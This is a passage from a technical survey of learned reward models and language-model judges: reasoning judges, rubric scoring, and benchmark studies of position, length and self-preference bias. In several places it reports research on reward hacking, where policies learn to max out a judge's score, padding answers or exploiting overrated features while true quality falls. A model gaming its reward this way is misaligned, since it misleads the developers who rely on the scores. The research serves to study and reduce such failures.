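Developers also have to know which shortcuts to look for, because many existing remedies, according to *DynaCF*, require someone to define the shortcuts in advance. A team can balance its data for length and formatting because researchers have studied both for years, but nobody at OpenAI had thought to balance it for mentions of goblins.

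## The view that more capable judges will close the gap

Many of the failures in the last section came from small or old reward models, which compute a score in one pass through the network. Some developers therefore blame weak judges rather than learned scoring itself. A judge that can follow an argument, check a sum and look up a fact would not need to rely on length or tone to assess quality, so its scores should be comparable across more prompts.

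Recent progress gives this view some support. Style misleads the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model far less often than it misled earlier reward models. Writing an answer and judging one also draw on much of the same knowledge, so judges should improve as language models do. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of its language models, NVIDIA says it trained a judge that produces text before a verdict because such judges had generalised better than Bradley–Terry models in several studies.

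### Reasoning before the verdict

A reward model has to turn everything it can tell about a response into a number at once. A reasoning judge is a language-model judge that writes out its assessment first. The judge $v$ reads the prompt $x$ and two responses, writes some reasoning $z$, and only then gives its verdict $I$:

$$z \sim v(\cdot \mid x, y_A, y_B), \qquad I \sim v(\cdot \mid x, y_A, y_B, z)$$

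Every token of $z$ takes another pass through the network, and each pass can use what the judge has already written. Given two answers to a mathematics problem, the judge can solve the problem itself and compare its result with both. A wrong answer then gains no advantage from being longer.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often small judges agreed with a much larger one. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B chose the larger judge's preferred response 79.8% of the time when it answered immediately and 85.0% when it reasoned first. After training on the larger judge's verdicts, it did so 90.0% and 94.8% of the time, respectively.

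Longer reasoning helped too. The researchers trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to score single responses, with reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. These judges' agreement with the larger judge, measured as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance, and 100 would mean perfect agreement.

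### Training a judge on known labels

Reinforcement learning can also improve the judge itself. The judge writes several assessments of the same response, and training favours those whose final verdict matches a known label. Nobody has to write the reasoning for it. For scores from 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues used the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the correct score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's, with a reward of −1 for an invalid score. If the correct score is 8, a judge that gives 6 earns 0.95 and one that gives 2 earns 0.56.

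Training can make a judge much more accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy at choosing between stories from Reddit from 60.0% to 83.2%. Training the judge to imitate a larger model's written reasoning raised its accuracy only to 64.7%.

Known labels are a weaker guide for judging than for mathematics, because bad reasoning seldom produces the right number in a mathematics problem but picks the right one of two responses about half the time, and training then rewards it. Wang and colleagues found flawed explanations behind 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts, a larger share than for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That difference fits the view that capability matters, though even the best of the three often reached correct verdicts through flawed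 reasoning.

Wang and colleagues therefore give the judge a bonus when its verdict is correct and its main criticisms match those a person wrote. Written criticisms are expensive, so a second model learns from a small set of them to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs. The Chinese company StepFun tested a judge with a second model of this kind in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Over 200 steps of policy training, this judge led to results 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark than the plain judge.

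### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric breaks quality into separate items that a judge can check one at a time. Each item $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it does not. The score is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts. One prompt asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The table applies that prompt's rubric to two invented responses, with the paper's weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important items, 0.3 for optional items and 0.9 for common mistakes to avoid.

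| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Contrasts polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses the role of solubility constants | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how emulsifiers could change solubility | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Analyses the chemical properties of the acid and solvents | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
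| Avoids applying constants for ionic compounds directly | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Adds further examples or detail | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | 5.3 | 4.3/5.3 = 0.81 | 4.3/5.3 = 0.81 |

The rubric makes each score easy to trace, but it gives the same score to a correct answer with two omissions and a thorough answer with the wrong conclusion. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle. They got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge decide how much a serious error matters.

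Dividing by the total weight puts every prompt on the same scale, but it does not make all rubrics equally strict, so a rubric can itself create a prompt offset. The dataset's reference answer to the boric acid question is a single sentence with the right conclusion. It would earn 1.9 of the 5.3 points, or 0.36, while an equally brief answer to a prompt whose rubric has two easy items could score 1.0.

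Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics produced better policies than plain ratings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark that grades medical answers with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% when the judge used in training simply rated its answers, and 35.9% when that judge had a rubric. Training with rubrics written by doctors gave a similar score, 34.8%. HealthBench favours rubric training because it also grades with rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7%.

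When the researchers repeated the training with judges of different sizes, the policies scored between 0.220 and 0.254 with plain ratings and between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics. The policy trained with the smallest judge gained the most from rubrics, 0.047, as expected if weak judges are the problem. But the range across judges narrowed only slightly, from 0.034 to 0.029.

A better judge also applies the same rubric more accurately. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and checked both judges against three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini was about seven times as likely as gpt-oss-120b to give credit for an item that all three rejected. Typically, it accepted a response that met only part of an item or covered the right topic without making the required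 point.

A judge that applies a rubric accurately can still miss what the rubric leaves out. After a policy's medical training with the stronger judge, frontier models given the rubric preferred its answer to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. A more capable judge could help here only if it also wrote a better rubric or was allowed to depart from the existing one.

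### References and tools

Judges often have to assess claims that they cannot verify from memory. A reference answer makes this easier because the judge only has to check whether two texts agree. In the HealthBench experiment, showing the judge a reference answer while it rated responses raised the policy's score from 23.9% to 31.7%, without any rubric. References also improved rubrics written by a language model, which led to a score of 35.9% when the model saw a reference answer and 32.0% when it did not.

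NVIDIA used reference answers to filter training data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). For questions about videos, a program compared structured answers with the reference, and a language model compared free-form answers. NVIDIA kept a free-form example only if the model's reported confidence in the match was at least 90%.

Tools can help when nobody has written a reference answer. A judge that can run code can execute a program instead of predicting what it will do, and one that can search the web can look up a date. But neither reference answers nor tools suit every prompt. If a prompt asks for any Wimbledon winner, a reference that names only one could lead a judge to reject the others, and a judge can't settle which of two haiku is better by searching the web.

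### Policies trained with reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning judges also train better policies. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as a reference judge in place of human preferences. It scored responses from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning (distillation), then trained with reinforcement learning using the reward above. Reinforcement learning mostly reduced malformed outputs.

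The researchers then used each judge to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and the reward for each response was the probability-weighted average of the ten possible scores. On 1,000 new prompts, they compared the training judge's scores with the reference judge's. A full run took about 120 hours, and running the reasoning judge required as many processors as training the policy.

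With non-reasoning judges, all the policies ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving in the reference judge's scores, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak, and its policies eventually got worse, although they did better than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

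| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

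Rubrics alone did not give the benefit that reasoning gave. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used it both when learning to score and when training the policy. Rubrics raised this judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before training and from 87.8 to 89.7 after training. The trained judge with rubrics slightly exceeded the best reasoning judge's agreement, but the policies trained with it still hacked the reward.

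However, some high-scoring policies had learned to produce outputs that judges overrate. The experiment therefore shows that training with a small reasoning judge can produce answers that a larger judge rates highly, but not that people would prefer those answers.

Distillation seems to have been essential, which may explain why Raychev and colleagues got a different result. They trained story-writing policies with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and compared the policies using a 32-billion-parameter reference judge that answered without reasoning. Reasoning judges were more accurate on existing stories at every size, but training with judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight settings.

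Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on the reference judge's verdicts, as Liu and colleagues did with the undistilled judges that failed. In both studies, the most successful judges had learned to reach verdicts the way the reference judge did, with reasoning in one study and without it in the other. Part of their advantage may come from this resemblance. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained without reasoning judges won 42, which is too close to half to settle the question.

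The clearest support for the capability view in their study is the effect of the judge's size. For judges that answered immediately, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points for the policy, enough to win about 69% of comparisons. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of a better judge levelled off on medical questions. It measured judges' agreement with frontier models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses rubric items or wrongly credits them. Judges with F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.83 trained equally good policies, while one with 0.54 trained much worse ones.

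### Which judges developers train with

Several developers of open-weight models have moved from reward models to judges that reason. DeepSeek made the most complete change. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional reward models with the policy itself, which judges responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging and its answers together. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. However, a model may overlook the same mistakes when judging as when writing.

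NVIDIA uses a separate judge. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it used reinforcement learning to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on human preferences. The judge's accuracy on two public benchmarks rose steadily during training. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge describes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. It compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so 16 responses would require 120 comparisons. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also follows written principles, which NVIDIA uses to guide the model's behaviour on subjects such as safety.

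StepFun's judge instead compares each response with one fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the new response is better. The method of Xu and colleagues is similar and also depends on how good the reference is. Like NVIDIA's comparisons, StepFun's design suits policy training better than pooled selection.

### Rewards checked by a program

The same developers avoid learned judges where they can. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or run tests on code. In the software stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*, the policy tries to fix a reported fault in a real code repository and receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. StepFun gives each checkable task its own verifier and uses the judge for the rest. In November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* described training on rewards from programs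 or rubrics as a standard stage of development.

Plesner and colleagues explain that these checks are appealing in mathematics and coding because they provide a nearly perfect reward signal. The checks also solve much of the consistency problem. A reward of 1 means that the answer passed its check, whether the prompt was about algebra or software, and a confident tone cannot change the result. If the tests are equally thorough, a lower average reward on one kind of prompt reflects harder tasks or weaker answers.

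Programs can check only a narrow range of tasks, which excludes most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as advice or a story. They also provide less information per response. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward given only at the end does not show which steps helped. A proof with one slip gets the same 0 as a page of nonsense, and a lucky guess gets the same 1 as a sound argument.

Developers therefore combine the two. Gunjal and colleagues note that a program-checked reward is a rubric with a single item of weight 1, so more items can cover what the program misses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises faulty steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is right. It also covers a project that used programs for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than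 using either alone.

### What the view predicts

If weak judges cause most of the inconsistency, more capable judges should be more consistent. Larger judges, and judges that reason for longer, should more often give the same verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped, and should give equally good responses more similar scores. Consistency should improve most where a judge can work out the answer or look it up, and least where people want different things, because a more capable judge still has to choose whose preference to follow.

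Prompt offsets are a sharper test of this view. A judge that understands quality well enough should use the same standard for an email summary and a haiku, even if its training never compared the two. Its average scores should then vary between prompts about as much as human ratings do. So far there is little sign of this. In the HelpSteer2 tests by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the average scores of both Claude judges varied far more between prompts than human ratings did, and the more capable judge did only slightly better.

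## How consistent language-model judges are when tested

A language-model judge may change its verdict when a developer runs the same comparison twice or swaps the order of the two responses. Its verdicts may contradict one another, or it may give the same wrong verdict every time. On the capability view, all of these problems should shrink as judges improve, but in tests only some do.

The largest comparison so far is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). It covers about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, collected in March and April 2026 on three benchmarks of paired responses. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons that experts labelled by preference, with ties allowed. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled by objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. The table shows seven of the judges.

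| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | The same, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.916 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.486 | 0.545 |
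| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.396 | 0.325 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.406 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.465 | 0.283 |

### Running the same comparison twice

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

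In their own tests, they ran each comparison three to five times at temperature 0 and measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench.

Repeatability did not rise with capability. Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest judges, was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, but it also had the largest position bias and was one of the least accurate judges on JudgeBench. A judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdict on every run, so repeatability doesn't show what a verdict is based on. For the same reason, averaging several runs reduces random variation but not position bias.

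### Swapping the two responses

Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and defined position bias as

$$\big|P(\text{first response wins}) - 0.5\big|$$

The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Small, cheap judges tended to be more biased, but there were many exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, and GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o-mini. The researchers turned off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that had it, so these results do not show how the same judges behave when they reason at length.

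A judge can have little position bias on average and still give verdicts that depend on the order of the responses. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 on MT-Bench, but swapping the responses changed 18.1% of its verdicts. This happens when a judge favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others, because these opposite preferences cancel in the average.

The published bias figures are also hard to reconcile with the swap rates. Suppose a judge must always name a winner. If it picks the first position in both orders on a share $f_1$ of pairs, and the second position in both orders on a share $f_2$, then

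$$P(\text{first response wins}) = 0.5 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2}$$

The bias can then be at most half of $f_1 + f_2$, the share of verdicts that a swap changes. A bias of 0.192 would require a swap to change at least 38% of verdicts, but it changed 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. The numbers would fit if the reported bias were the whole difference $f_1 - f_2$, and ties may also have affected them. The swap rates are easier to interpret than the reported bias.

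Those swap rates support the capability view on JudgeBench, where one response is correct, so a judge that can work out the answer should depend less on the order. The eight judges with the highest kappa there changed 2% to 16% of their verdicts after a swap, and the other nine changed 10% to 38%. Part of the link between higher kappa and fewer changed verdicts is automatic, since a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. But the two best judges also changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while most others changed more.

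Order matters more on some long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on each pair of texts in both orders. The pairs were either creative writing, averaging about 3,500 tokens per text, or medical reviews, averaging about 4,800. Judges compared the medical reviews by how insightful they were. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge picked the same position both times, and so chose a different text each time.

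| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

On the medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 56% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected from a judge that picks at random. On the 44% of pairs where it kept its choice after the swap, it agreed with the experts only about 30% of the time, if there were no ties. This estimate comes from its overall accuracy of 41%. A pair with contradictory verdicts counts as half right, so those pairs contributed about 28 points, and the consistent pairs contributed the other 13.

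Contrary to the prediction, neither a newer model nor reasoning reliably helped. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3-32B contradict itself more often on both datasets. The medical dataset has only 180 comparisons, though, so a gap of a few points between two judges means little. Length itself may not be the cause, because when Chen and colleagues sorted the texts in each dataset by length, accuracy fell as texts got longer on some datasets but not on the medical reviews or the creative writing.

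### Verdicts that contradict one another

A single judge contradicts itself if its preferences form a cycle, such as preferring $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of six small judges. The judges compared 200 school reading texts by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. They found no full cycles. The most common irregularity was that $A$ tied with $B$ and $B$ tied with $C$, but $A$ did not tie with $C$. It affected 4% to 29% of sets of three texts, depending on the judge.

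This pattern is not necessarily a mistake. If three essays have true qualities of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, a judge that can only detect differences above 0.5 will call each neighbouring pair a tie but correctly prefer the third essay to the first. Larger judges usually produced fewer of these irregularities than smaller ones from the same family.

The result may depend on showing every pair in both orders, since a verdict from a single order cannot become a tie in this way. Developers who train on a judge's raw preferences may still need to deal with contradictions. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, 2025) reports that removing conflicts from AI feedback made reinforcement learning more stable.

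#### One rule or fifty-seven

Contradictions also arise when a judge checks a response against written rules. Let $v_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that a response breaks rule $j$ when it checks that rule alone, and 0 otherwise. A response breaks a set of rules if it breaks any of them, so the verdict on the whole set should be

$$v_{\text{set}} = \max_j v_j$$

In November 2026, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, showed that judges often violate this equation. In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot answers that it is generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and does not recommend asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this answer broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules taken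 from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

When a judge's verdicts on a rule conflicted, the judge was almost always more lenient when the rule was part of a larger set than when it was checked alone. These contradictions became more common for every model tested as the set grew. A policy trained on verdicts about the whole set could therefore earn full reward for responses that the same judge would reject if it checked one rule at a time.

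Some of the growth with set size could come from false alarms adding up across single-rule checks. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of these checks, and the errors are independent, then 57 checks produce at least one false alarm for 44% of faultless responses. In those cases, the verdict from checking all the rules together would be correct. But that verdict is clearly wrong in some other cases. In one, a user who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether to take over from a drunker driver, and the chatbot says yes. GPT-OSS-120B flagged the response for encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked the relevant rule alone, but described the advice as safe when it checked all 57 rules together.

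Training judges further and rewriting the rules more clearly made them more consistent, but prompting them to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. The benefit of clearer rules suggests that some contradictions came from ambiguous wording, which a more capable judge would face too. The same problem could affect rubrics, because developers can have a judge check the items one at a time or all at once.

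### Agreement with the right answer

Judges can be stable, unaffected by order and free of contradictions, and still be wrong. The usual test is how often they match human labels, and Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On RewardBench, GPT-5.4 matched the label for 94.0% of pairs. The preferred response was equally likely to be in either position, so chance agreement is 50%, and

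$$\kappa = \frac{0.940 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.88$$

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges. The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 84.9%, and with three possible verdicts, chance agreement is about one third. Correcting for chance would then give a kappa of 0.77, but the reported kappa is 0.511. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. If so, most of the gap comes from judges picking a winner in pairs that people called ties, which is a form of oversensitivity.

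MT-Bench also leaves little room for a better judge to score higher. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people agree with one another on 81% to 82% of MT-Bench comparisons. The 21 judges matched human labels on 79% to 85%. Capability makes a large difference on JudgeBench, where correctness decides the label. Kappa there rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, while the same three models scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench.

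A judge's rank therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper's abstract gives the largest change as 14 places, but its results section and kappa values give 15.) More than half of the judges moved by at least four places, partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close that tiny differences change the order.

On long texts, even recent judges were often wrong. Chen and colleagues tested eight judges with four ways of prompting them and found an average accuracy of 56%, with the best combination reaching 67%. Reference answers helped most on tasks that involved checking a final answer, raising average accuracy from 55% to 82%. On other tasks, judges often mistook broad coverage for quality. One user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long,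 but only a few sentences addressed that problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87.

A judge can also fail by scoring everything alike, even though its scores would look very repeatable. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied reviews of papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. The ratings in reviews written entirely by AI were so close together that they did not separate strong papers from weak ones.

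### Length and other irrelevant features

Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that verbosity bias has become much smaller since 2023.

However, this correlation reflects quality as well as bias, since better responses are often longer. A judge that unfairly penalised length might show no correlation. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to vary it without changing how the responses rank in quality.

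Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested how length and several other features affect judges' verdicts. They had a language model rewrite human-labelled pairs, adding the feature to the worse response and removing it from the better one. They kept a rewritten pair only if a stronger model still preferred the better response. To test for position bias, they moved the better response from first to second place. In separate tests, they told the judge that 90% of people preferred the worse response, or added a statement of the writer's race to the start of the better one. The table shows how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after each change. The last column averages all 12 features tested.

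| Judge | Length | Position | Claimed majority | Writer's race | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 52.8% | 43.6% | 21.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 45.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% | 22.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 25.4% | 22.6% | 16.9% | 12.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 12.7% | 10.2% |

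Answer length clearly still affected judges from 2025, including reasoning models. The race result is harder to interpret because an irrelevant personal statement also makes an answer slightly worse.

These percentages overstate bias for the best judges because they count only the verdicts that became wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 of its 4,504 verdicts from right to wrong, but it changed another 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. The net effect of the irrelevant features was about ten times smaller for the more capable judge, which is good evidence for the capability view. Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning for much of the improvement, but Kimi-K2-Instruct, which did not use long reasoning, did almost as well as o4-mini, so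 general capability may explain part of it.

High accuracy on ordinary pairs did not guarantee resistance to these features. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool for testing judges, led to a similar finding. Researchers edited responses without changing their meaning, for example by reformatting or paraphrasing them, and none of the four judges they tried was reliable on all four benchmarks.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

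A language model may also favour responses it wrote. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They had 20 models answer the same 100 prompts, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate every answer from 0 to 10. They treated answers as equally good if their average ratings were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, it compared two answers by other models, one of which the researchers had designated as the target, and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is the share in which it chose the target both times. Self-preference is the difference:

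$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −0.097 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no difference. Stronger models were not consistently fairer. Even the model best at telling good answers from bad ones can have a large bias for or against its own answers.

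The baseline column also shows how much each judge depended on order. The target is chosen arbitrarily, so a judge that always kept its choice when the responses were swapped would pick the target about half the time. Llama-3.2-3B picked it in 0.7% of pairs, so it kept its choice in only about 1.4%. Its self-preference was almost zero because position decided nearly every verdict, not because the judge was fair.

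The baseline cannot remove a preference for a style. Suppose a judge prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers. This preference averages out in the baseline comparisons, because the answer with bullet points is the target about half the time, but it favours the judge's own answers every time they are compared with others. The measure therefore includes any preference a judge has for its own answers over others that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated equally, whatever the reason. It also depends on those ratings, which matched the groupings of human experts for 79.8% of pairs on deliberately difficult cases.

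*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures whether models rank their own answers to medical questions higher than other judges rank the same answers. On average they did, with and without a rubric, though the size of the bias varied by measure. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced one measure of the bias. No physicians assessed the answers, so a judge that ranked its own answer higher than the others did may sometimes have been right.

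A judge's bias toward its own answers may extend to answers from related models, which would affect developers who use one model to judge another from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this with judges that never score their own answers. It also describes earlier work that used tasks with checkable answers, where researchers can see when a judge preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one.

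### Whether inconsistency on close pairs matters

Brocai and Becker argue that many of these tests are misleading because they treat every pair alike. When two responses are almost equally good, a judge's verdict may easily change, but the change costs little. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by exactly the gap $\Delta$ between the responses' true scores:

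$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$$

The better response should win 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 95% of the time when it is 3. A verdict for the worse response is therefore unsurprising at the smaller gap but strong evidence of a mistake at the larger one.

The argument was first tested in a simulation. All the simulated judges agreed with people on 60% of pairs, but their errors fell on different pairs. The judges that made more of their errors on pairs far apart in quality were much worse at recovering the human ranking.

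Real judges showed a similar pattern. The table gives results for four judges on the reading texts. The middle columns show how often each judge kept its choice after a swap, for all pairs, the quarter of pairs closest in human-rated difficulty, and the quarter farthest apart. The last column shows the rank correlation between the judge's final ranking and the human one.

| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | Correlation with human ranking |
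|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on most pairs but ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the quarter of pairs that were farthest apart. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for the quarter that were closest together, and neither was statistically significant. These results come from only 12 data points, all from small judges and school texts.

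The argument is convincing for rankings of many texts, where each text takes part in many comparisons and random errors average out. It is weaker for training, because many of the responses a judge ranks in best-of-n and GRPO are close in quality. Random changes of verdict add noise in these close comparisons, but a consistent preference is worse. A judge that decided close pairs by length would still rank varied texts well, but a policy could raise its reward by writing longer answers. Brocai and Becker agree that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks become harder.

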